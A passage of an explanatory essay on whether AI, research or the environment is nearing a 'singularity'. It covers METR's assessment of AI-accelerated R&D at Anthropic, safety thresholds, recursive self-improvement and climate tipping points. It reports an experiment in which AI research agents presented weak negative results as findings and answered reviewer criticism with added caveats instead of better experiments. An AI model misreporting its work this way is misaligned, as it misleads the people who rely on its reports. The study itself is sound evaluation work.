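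Papers also cite more work than they used to. The longer a paper's reference list, the more likely it is that later papers citing it will also cite one of its sources, which lowers its disruption score even if the science is just as original. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) reanalysed the data with this in mind in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* and, according to The Economist, found that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) reports that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially in information technology.

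Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, doubt that the index measures originality at all. Using data from another study, they found that Iraq and Nigeria had the largest shares of disruptive papers, at 57.5 and 56 percent, while China had 26.9 percent. They note that three later papers are enough to give a paper a positive score. They think the index reflects referencing habits, which differ between countries and fields.

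Park and colleagues reply that studies based on the wording of papers rather than citations also find a decline. That helps their case, but new words in titles don't measure discovery directly either. Bloom and colleagues measured changes in chips, crops and incomes, so their evidence is more useful for judging whether knowledge is getting harder to produce.

### What AI proved in 2026

Nearly all of this evidence describes human researchers. In 2026, AI solved problems that had defeated them for decades or longer. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is about as hard as the hardest problems whose answers are easy to check. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the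 conjecture for years, described the proof's construction as completely new. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

These proofs count against one part of Thorstad's argument, his claim that the difficulty lies in the ideas that remain and not in the researcher. The Riemann hypothesis did not change during the 167 years in which generations of mathematicians failed to prove it, and then a different kind of researcher succeeded. Some of what economists measure as ideas getting harder to find may therefore be people reaching the limits of their abilities.

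The proofs don't show that each advance makes the next one easier. A new kind of researcher could quickly solve problems that had been just out of human reach, then slow down when it reaches ones that are hard for it too. A few spectacular successes also don't show whether AI's research productivity is rising or falling, because measuring that requires counting the failed attempts and the cost of the computing.

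Ordinary scientists report a more modest change. In *AI in Science* (2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. If they are right and use the time for research, they could do about a fifth more work in a 40-hour week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to testing and checking.

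For these scientists, ideas in the everyday sense seem to be getting easier to find. But a hypothesis becomes knowledge only when someone tests it, and many of these scientists now produce hypotheses faster than they can test them.

### Why biology may not follow mathematics

Alpöge's proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Volunteers who maintain Lean certified it the next day, without anyone having to read it all first. An AI can therefore try many approaches to a theorem and discard the wrong ones using only computing power.

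In biology, testing a hypothesis usually requires an experiment. Suppose a laboratory can test 50 hypotheses a year and one in ten is right, so it makes five discoveries. If AI suggests ten times as many hypotheses of the same quality, the laboratory still makes five discoveries and has a longer backlog. If AI instead picks better hypotheses, so that one in five is right, it makes ten. Even if every hypothesis were right, the laboratory could make only 50 discoveries a year unless AI also made the tests faster, for example by running laboratory robots or simulating experiments accurately enough to replace some of them.

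Engineering has similar delays. A battery has to survive years of charging, and a bridge has to withstand loads and weather that its designers may not have anticipated. Engineers can simulate a great deal, but a simulation includes only the effects somebody has put into it. In mathematics, by contrast, the axioms and definitions settle in advance everything a proof has to take into account.

A computer-checked proof may also change less outside mathematics than its fame suggests. Mathematicians had long expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true and had proved many theorems that assume it. The proof makes those results certain, but most people who relied on them will not do anything differently. Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the theorem is interesting, so even in mathematics people still have to decide which of the many correct results are worth understanding.

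### The measurement that would settle it

The best test of whether AI makes ideas easier to find would be to repeat the calculation by Bloom and colleagues, counting spending on AI as research effort. Leaving out that spending would make any speed-up look like a gain in productivity. Suppose a field spends $10 billion a year on research and its products improve by 3 percent a year, or 0.3 percentage points per billion. It then spends another $5 billion a year on AI. Ideas have become easier to find only if improvement now exceeds 4.5 percent a year. At 4 percent, each billion brings only 0.27 points, so progress is faster but more expensive. At 6 percent, each billion brings 0.4 points.

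Economists would need to measure research productivity in fields that depend on physical tests, such as drugs, crops and batteries, as well as in software and mathematics. New drugs take about a decade to reach patients, so an earlier sign would be the total cost per hypothesis that survives testing, including the ones that fail. The trend over several generations of AI matters more than the first result. If productivity rises with each generation, knowledge is getting easier to produce, as the optimists expect. If it jumps once and then goes back to falling by 5 percent a year, AI will have given research a large one-time boost, but ideas will still be getting harder to find.

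## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

AI research is a good place to look for rising research productivity because its results come quickly. Until recently, however, outsiders mostly had to rely on what AI companies chose to announce about how much AI was helping its developers.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has begun comes from METR, the nonprofit that publishes the time horizon. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked inside Anthropic. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied the benchmark scores of unreleased models, the computing power used in training, headcount and the use of AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

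METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks, those with a clear test of success, about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The estimate relies mainly on an index that puts a model's results on many benchmarks on a single scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than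 its competitors' are. If the first is right, part of the measured acceleration isn't real, because the earlier progress looks slower than it was.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recently published an estimate of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old speed.

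METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train AI, did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. METR calls the 80 percent figure substantially uncertain.

Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures in informal polls. Those who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's speed-up can differ from the company's. Both figures could still be right. By the bottleneck formula in an earlier section, a twelvefold speed-up of some tasks doubles the overall pace if about 45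 percent of the original work is not sped up.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR admits that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and called the information commercially sensitive.

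Thezvi takes the redactions to mean that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be so, but METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, among other material. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next twelve months, but its view changed several times as it received more detail, and it is not confident in its final view.

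### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, gives figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale used for the first measure, which comes from the research group Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 it works with no person involved.

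Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's count, the share of its research at level 4 rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Mint gives the starting point as less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic assessed its own work, using a prototype method and internal records such as Slack messages.

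Even if the figure is accurate, it explains little of the doubled pace. If the 26 percent of work that AI leads took no time, and the rest took as long as before, research would run only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger effect has to come from the work that people and AI do together. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. The rise from 1 to 26 percent is more useful as a sign of where the company is heading.

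Other figures from Anthropic also show output rising much faster than progress. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company added to its products in May 2026, and engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. But people have to check what the agents produce, and Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that human attention is now the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

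OpenAI published mixed evidence in September 2026. Chan and colleagues cite its account of its own work, *Research acceleration*, as one of their sources for the statement that the best AI systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours to days. In 2023, AI could manage only tasks that take a few seconds. But Chan and colleagues also report that OpenAI's documentation for its GPT-6 Astra model, published the same month, lists debugging problems from the company's research that the model failed to solve and that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

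Some companies' claims are hard to verify. In July, OpenAI advertised that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that Sol's contribution to the smaller model does not appear in OpenAI's 81-page technical document.

### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

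Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI progress. Its public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. The private version was less firm. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private report.

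In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

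On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies whether the company observes or only expects such a speed-up. Anthropic said it expected one, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, and that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

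The statement is therefore mostly a forecast, and adds little to METR's evidence about the present. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, which gave it reasons both to overstate and to understate its progress. Investors like fast progress, but crossing its own safety threshold invites more scrutiny from regulators.

### Two papers that AI could not write

The clearest evidence against a loop that could run without people comes from a small but carefully designed experiment. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test AI on research that no computer can score. Most tests of AI as a researcher give it a number to improve, such as the speed of a training program. Other researchers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but peer review there is erratic. When one leading conference had two committees judge the same papers, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other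 accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore used two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public. They gave each paper's main question to an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credits for experiments, and full access to the web, but it could not look up the answers because they were unpublished. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the result as if it were a conference submission.

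Reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas closely resembled the ones the human authors had pursued. But they tested those ideas on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially, concluded that the ideas were wrong, and presented these weak negative results as findings.

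They also used their resources badly. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The researchers had told them to get their drafts reviewed by other AI systems, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. Many of the reviews raised the same problems that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats when they needed better experiments. They also exceeded the paper's length limit.

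A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software for running agents, reproduced nearly all of these failures, so the first setup is less likely to have caused them.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The models tested are no longer the best available, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer ones. On the other side, Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that wrote a paper good enough to pass review at a conference workshop, which is easier than passing review at the main conference. They also cite AI that beat human experts on a research problem in AI safety.

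These results are compatible with METR's, because AI can double the pace of well-specified work while people choose the questions and notice when an approach has failed. METR warns that its index concentrates on tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. The models of an intelligence explosion in earlier sections assume that AI does all the research, but Opus 4.8 did worst at judging what to try next.

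### Whether experiments need bigger computers

Even if AI learned that judgement, millions of automated researchers would have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments. Epoch AI found that experiments already used most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, whose 2025 paper is the main test of this limit, collected figures on staff, wages and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They used changes in each company's mix of people and chips as relative prices changed to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, the same σ that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If it is below 1, extra researchers soon have nothing useful to do.

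Their answer depends on how they measure computing power. If they count calculations, computing became much cheaper compared with researchers, and the companies bought far more of it per person. That gives a σ of about 2.6, so a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion. But perhaps an experiment is informative only if it is nearly as large as the models it is meant to improve, in which case the right unit is one near-frontier experiment. Such experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew faster than chips got cheaper. The companies hardly changed the number of them per researcher, which gives a σ of about zero.

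These assumptions can give very different results. For example, a laboratory might have enough computing power for 100 experiments, each using 1 percent as much as its largest training run. Later, its largest run is ten times bigger, and it has five times as much computing power for experiments. It can now run 500 experiments if the old size is still useful, but only 50 if each must still use 1 percent of the largest run, however many AI researchers have ideas to test.

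Chan and colleagues consider the question open. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a very large model, but researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do so. Whitfill and Wu's sample covers only four companies, over a period before AI did much research. METR assessed computing power for experiments and found no sign that a shortage would stop progress within a year, but the evidence for that is not public.

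### Why a doubled pace need not last

Even with no shortage of chips, a speed-up can fade. Suppose a company's software doubles in quality every year because its research effort doubles every year, and that doubling the effort at any point doubles the pace of progress. The company then gives all its researchers an AI tool that doubles what they can do but never improves. The pace doubles at once, but the researchers use up the easier improvements sooner. After one year the pace is only a third above the old one, after two years 14 percent, and after three years 7 percent. The company ends up permanently one year ahead of where it would have been, but its software improves at the old pace.

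The speed-up continues only if each improvement in the software makes the researchers more productive again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, including Whitfill and Wu, gives the condition for this to become an explosion. As an earlier section explained, the returns to research effort, r, multiplied by the strength of the feedback from software to research effort, must exceed 1.

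A product below 1 can still speed up research for good. If P is the product, the standard equation gives

long-run pace = (pace without AI's help)/(1 − P),

as long as the company keeps adding people and chips at its usual rate.

| Product P | Long-run pace compared with research without AI |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | the same |
| 0.5 | twice as fast |
| 0.75 | four times as fast |
| 0.9 | ten times as fast |
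| 1 or more | no steady pace, progress keeps accelerating |

If a company's P were 0.5 and stayed there, its progress would be twice as fast but would not accelerate further, and it would slow down if spending stopped growing. A company whose P was rising from 0.5 towards 1 would also see its pace double on the way. One year of data cannot distinguish between these cases, so METR's estimate does not show whether Anthropic is close to an explosion or safely far from one. Chan and colleagues, writing before METR published, cite Cunningham and co-authors' judgement that gains had not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

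Others draw a firmer conclusion from the trend. Thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away, and quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's automation figures, that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Those figures rose very quickly, but a share cannot exceed 100 percent, so the growth must eventually slow. The last tasks to be automated may be the ones the agents failed in the test by Kirgis and colleagues.

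### Looking for a break in economic data

If machines were taking over invention across the economy, the effect should eventually appear in national statistics. In "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" (2021), William Nordhaus, the economist who had criticised Forrester's world model in 1973, asked whether information technology can replace other inputs easily enough to make growth accelerate without limit. If it can, he reasoned, productivity growth should speed up, the owners of capital should receive a rising share of income, and computers and software should make up a growing share of capital. Wages should also grow faster at first, because each worker has more machines to work with.

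Most of Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity failed, and he concluded that one was not near. Productivity growth was not accelerating. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but so slowly that a singularity would be many decades away even if the trends continued.

Newer American figures are available for three of the signs:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Newer figure |
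| --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | Output per hour rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly | Employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of national income in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Information technology becomes a larger part of capital | Yes, slowly | Computing's share of business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent |

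The productivity figure that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published in November 2026 is at the low end of its range over the previous two years and close to the average since the Second World War, so it shows no sign of a break from the past.

More strikingly, the International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees received less than half of national income. The share is moving in the direction Nordhaus's test requires. But it had been falling for decades, long before AI wrote much code, and economists also attribute the decline to factors such as growing market power and weaker trade unions. If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should also be rising quickly.

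The third row uses Jones and Tonetti's measure of computing, which counts the income that goes to pay for the equipment, whereas Nordhaus's counts the equipment's value. Spending on AI has grown enormously since, so this is the sign most likely to change in the next few years.

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, a fast rate for a rich country, according to the government's revised estimate. Investment in AI was one reason for the upward revision, but building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI inside it ever makes anyone more productive. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimated in "The AI Boom's Two Engines" (2026) that data-centre construction had so far raised American output by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the money is spent on imported equipment. Adding the effect of the stock-market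 boom brings the total to about 0.6 percent, which is less than four months of growth at an ordinary rate of 2 percent a year. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

These statistics are evidence against a singularity having already begun in the whole economy. They provide little evidence about whether AI research is close to one, because a feedback loop confined to AI laboratories would not show up in them yet.

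### Who could tell

Most of the measurements that would settle the matter have to come from inside the AI companies:

| What to measure | What a self-sustaining speed-up would look like | Who has the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress in software compared with spending on research | Progress keeps accelerating while spending on people and chips grows no faster than before | AI companies |
| How research spending divides among people, experiments and running AI | AI gets a growing share and each dollar spent on it still brings as much progress | AI companies |
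| Research that AI carries out alone, including the choice of question | The share approaches 100 percent without stalling | AI companies |
| Time between one model and its successor | Each generation takes less time, with gains as large as before | AI companies, while outsiders see only releases |
| Tests on unpublished research questions | Experts accept work that AI did alone | Anyone with access to the models and willing authors |
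| Productivity and labour's share of income | Productivity accelerates while labour's share falls quickly | Government statisticians, after a delay |

The second row matters most for Cunningham and co-authors' threshold, since nobody can estimate r well without it. Chan and colleagues write that existing laws either do not properly cover AI that companies use only internally, or do not specify what companies must report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but these are incomplete and inconsistent across companies. Instead of polling employees, who can only guess how much faster they have become, a company could measure the effect of AI directly by giving a new model to some research teams a few months before others and comparing their results.

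Anthropic says it plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work within the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Whether this improves on METR's eleven weeks of access depends largely on how much those evaluators may publish. METR saw one company's pace of progress, computing budgets and evidence on bottlenecks, but most of what persuaded it remains secret.

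## Whether environmental stress causes abrupt, irreversible change

Supporters of the environmental version of the singularity claim have to show that a limit exists and that crossing it is irreversible. The World3 model cannot settle either point, because its builders assumed the limits. Evidence on ice, oceans and forests bears on both points, and it is public, whereas AI companies keep most of the evidence on self-improving AI to themselves.

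### How an ice sheet tips

Greenland's ice sheet is more than three kilometres thick at its centre, so its surface lies in cold air. Air is roughly 0.65°C warmer for every 100 metres lower in altitude. If a warmer climate melts the surface faster than snow replaces it, the surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster still.

The outcome depends on the strength of this loop. Suppose warming lowers the surface by 100 metres, and the warmer air there melts enough extra ice to lower it by another 50. The next round lowers it by 25, and the surface eventually settles about 200 metres below where it began. But if every 100 metres of sinking causes another 100 or more, the surface keeps sinking even after the climate stops warming. A similar condition applies to an intelligence explosion.

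Greenland's ice sheet has a tipping point because its melting can sustain itself. In *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022) also require the change to have large and widespread effects before they call it a climate tipping point. They do not require it to be abrupt or irreversible, although people often use "tipping point" to imply both.

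By one common definition, a change is abrupt if it happens faster than its cause. It is irreversible if removing the cause does not undo it within a time that matters to people. Arctic summer sea ice is shrinking fast, and ice-free Septembers will become common beyond 2°C of warming. But the loss keeps pace with the warming, and the ice would grow back in a cooler climate, so summer sea ice probably has no tipping point.

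Greenland's ice would take between 1,000 and 15,000 years to melt, but regrowing it would be much harder. A full ice sheet forms there only if the world is less than about 0.5°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. Once formed, it can survive up to about 1.5°C of warming, so between those temperatures the state of Greenland's ice depends on its history. *Status of Earth system tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues, 2025) cites a model in which the southern part of the ice sheet loses enough ice to raise sea level by 40 centimetres. Full regrowth then takes tens of thousands of years and requires greenhouse gas levels below pre-industrial ones.

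Many small systems can tip without causing an abrupt change in their combined effect. Pockets of frozen methane under the seabed each have a threshold, but they cross it at different temperatures, so their total methane release rises roughly in proportion to warming.

### Thresholds and timescales

Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed more than 220 papers and identified 16 parts of the climate system that could tip. Nine of them affect the whole planet's climate, and the other seven mainly affect their own regions. These are ten of the 16:

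| Part of the climate system | Warming that tips it (range) | Time the change takes (range) | Effect on global temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C (1–2) | about 10 years | negligible |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) | +0.13°C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1–3) | 2,000 years (500–13,000) | +0.05°C |
| Abrupt thaw of frozen northern soils | 1.5°C (1–2.3) | 200 years (100–300) | slight warming |
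| Deep mixing in the Labrador and Irminger Seas | 1.8°C (1.1–3.8) | 10 years (5–50) | −0.5°C |
| Mountain glaciers | 2°C (1.5–3) | 200 years (50–1,000) | +0.08°C |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2–6) | 100 years (50–200) | +0.1°C |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C (1.4–8) | 50 years (15–300) | −0.5°C |
| Collapse of carbon-rich frozen soils | 4°C (3–6) | 50 years (10–300) | +0.2 to +0.4°C |
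| Land-based East Antarctic ice sheet | 7.5°C (5–10) | more than 10,000 years | +0.6°C |

"Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points" (Armstrong McKay et al., 2022) classes a tipping point as "possible" once warming passes the low end of the estimated range for its threshold, and "likely" once warming passes the best estimate. In a plain-language explainer of the same title, Armstrong McKay (2022) counts five tipping points as possible at about 1.1°C, the level of warming at the time. At 1.5°C, four of those become likely and another five become possible.

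These labels are less precise than they sound. In *Global warming above 1.5C could trigger 'multiple' tipping points*, Tandon (2022) reported that Sebastian Bathiany, a climate researcher at the Technical University of Munich who did not work on the paper, warned against reading the ranges as statistical probabilities. The ranges rely on expert judgement, which Armstrong McKay called "inevitably subjective", to combine results from models, ancient climates and observations. The range for the Atlantic circulation, 1.4 to 8°C, is too wide to be much help in predicting what would happen at 2°C.

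Slow changes leave time to act even when people cannot reverse them. Ice sheets respond so slowly that they might survive a few decades above their thresholds if temperatures then fell. Sea-level rise also depends on later decisions. Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher* reports an estimate that emissions up to 2050 under current policies could commit the world to 30 centimetres of extra rise by 2300. Continuing those policies to 2090 would increase this to 80 centimetres, but deep emissions cuts could avoid about 60 centimetres of that rise.

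### Coral reefs

In October 2025 the second *Global Tipping Points Report*, by 160 researchers, announced that warm-water coral reefs were the first major system to reach their tipping point. It lowered the best estimate of that tipping point from 1.5°C of warming to 1.2°C, with a range of 1 to 1.5°C. In *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025) put current warming at about 1.35°C and pointed out that warming in 2024 had exceeded 1.5°C.

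Corals depend on algae that live in their tissue and feed them. In overly hot water they bleach, which means they expel the algae and turn white, and they often starve. The fastest-growing corals need ten to fifteen years to recover from severe bleaching. Terry Hughes and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018 that the typical gap between severe events had shrunk to six years, from 25 to 30 years in the early 1980s. The bleaching of 2023 to 2025 was the worst on record. Reefs that keep losing corals faster than they regrow can end up covered in seaweed, which stops young corals from settling.

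Warm-water reefs are declining fast, but the measurements don't establish that they have passed the tipping point. Warming has passed a best estimate of the threshold, and reefs differ in how much heat they tolerate. Peter Mumby, a reef scientist at the University of Queensland, accepted that reefs were declining, but told the Guardian that some might remain viable even at 2°C. According to Science News (2025), the report's position is that warm-water reefs are virtually certain to pass a point of no return even if warming stops at 1.5°C. Losing them would harm hundreds of millions of people who rely on them for food and coastal protection, but would hardly affect the planet's temperature.

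Among other changes, Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2025) suggested 0.5°C of warming as a cautious limit for West Antarctica, a level the world passed decades ago. They also judged that 1.5°C could cause widespread dieback in the Amazon if people keep clearing the forest. They remained confident that Arctic summer sea ice and the jet stream have no tipping point. Their confidence ratings are about whether a system can tip under plausible conditions, not whether it will.

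### The Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the north the water cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and flows back south at depth. This keeps northern Europe mild. The current also maintains itself by bringing the salt that makes the northern water dense. Rain and meltwater dilute the salt and weaken the current, which then brings less salt and weakens further. A collapse could cool the region around the North Atlantic by 4 to 10°C and weaken the monsoons of Africa and Asia.

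Published estimates of when the Atlantic overturning circulation might collapse differ by thousands of years. Systems approaching a tipping point recover more and more slowly from small disturbances. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used this property to extrapolate from sea-surface temperatures since 1870 to the year when recovery would stop, and got 2057, with a 95 percent range of 2025 to 2095. In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation with different data and assumptions, and got dates from 2050 to 8065. Because the results vary so widely, the method cannot date a collapse, though it may detect weakening.

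Climate models disagree as well. René van Westen and colleagues at Utrecht University estimated in 2025 that a collapse would begin around 2063 under intermediate emissions and around 2055 under high ones. In model runs that Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined that year, the circulation shut down only after 2100. Jonathan Baker and colleagues found that a weakened circulation survived extreme warming in all 34 models they tested, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water up to the surface. Some of the disagreement comes from definitions, since a collapse that begins in 2060 may take a century to finish, and researchers draw the line between "weak" and "collapsed" in different places.

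A Utrecht study published in August 2026 suggests that no single temperature is the threshold for collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation. Tastan Sevinc (2026), in *Rapid rise in CO2 levels could threaten key Atlantic Ocean circulation*, reports that the researchers compared carbon dioxide rising by 2.5 parts per million a year with a rise of 0.5. In the fast case, the circulation could collapse at around 2°C of warming, but in the slow case it survived 4°C or more because the deep ocean had time to adjust. Carbon dioxide now rises by about 3.2 parts per million a year. At that rate, it would reach double its pre-industrial level in about 40 years, compared with about 260 years in the slow case.

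Warming is also accelerating. CBS News' *Climate change pushed Earth to its limits in 2026* (2026) cites a rate of 0.36°C per decade between 2010 and 2024, almost twice the rate of the preceding forty years. The year 2025 was about 1.43°C warmer than pre-industrial times, so at that pace the world would reach 2°C of warming in around 16 years.

The other study, from the Danish Meteorological Institute, found no point of no return. According to UA.News' *Model found no point of no return for AMOC collapse*, the researchers warmed their model by about 7°C, and the flow fell from 17 million to 6 million cubic metres a second. It began to recover as soon as temperatures fell, but full recovery took centuries.

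Each of these studies relies on one model, and the Danish researchers ask for tests with others. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also warned in 2021 that models in general may overstate the circulation's stability. A collapse that begins this century is therefore plausible, but no published date deserves much confidence. Losing two-thirds of the flow for several centuries would be a disaster for the people living through it, even if the change proved reversible.

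### Could the whole planet tip?

In *Approaching a state shift in Earth's biosphere* (2012), Anthony Barnosky and colleagues argued that the planet's living systems could all change suddenly together, as a lake can suddenly turn murky. They cited past mass extinctions and the end of the last ice age, when about half of large mammal species died out. They calculated that people had already transformed 43 percent of the land and would pass 50 percent when the population reached 8.2 billion, which they expected by 2025. Based on studies of smaller landscapes, they thought the remaining land might also change suddenly once people had transformed between 50 and 90 percent.

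Population passed 8.2 billion as projected, and no planet-wide shift is visible. This is weak evidence against Barnosky and colleagues, since their range extends to 90 percent and they thought a shift could take time to show. The past cases weaken their argument more. The ice age took more than 3,000 years to end, and orbital changes, greenhouse gases and ocean currents acted on the whole planet at once. The planet's response to those forces does not establish that clearing forests country by country would have the same result.

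In *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?* (2013), Barry Brook and colleagues argued that the land could tip as a whole only if its regions responded to pressure in much the same way, or were so strongly connected that a change in one continent would spread to the next. They found that neither condition generally holds.

If a hundred regions had thresholds spread evenly between 1 and 5°C of warming, every tenth of a degree would tip two or three more of them, and the world as a whole would change smoothly. If all the thresholds lay between 1.9 and 2.1°C, the world would change abruptly. It could also change abruptly with spread-out thresholds if each region that tipped pushed the others closer to theirs. Brook and colleagues also worried that a supposed global threshold encourages complacency before it is reached and fatalism afterward.

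Their argument is convincing for ecosystems on land, which are only loosely connected. It applies less well to the air and the ocean, which carry heat, water and carbon around the world. Tim Lenton and Hywel Williams made a similar point in a 2013 reply, noting that past global shifts were rare and came from the planet's coupled systems, not from the sum of changes in local ecosystems.

### Hothouse Earth

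The best-known proposal for how such a coupling might work is the "hothouse Earth" hypothesis of Will Steffen and colleagues (2018). They suggested that warming of about 2°C might set off enough feedbacks to carry the planet to 4 or 5°C, even if people cut their emissions. They estimated that by 2100, feedbacks such as thawing soils, dying forests and weaker natural carbon uptake would add 0.47°C to a warming of 2°C, with a range of 0.24 to 0.66°C.

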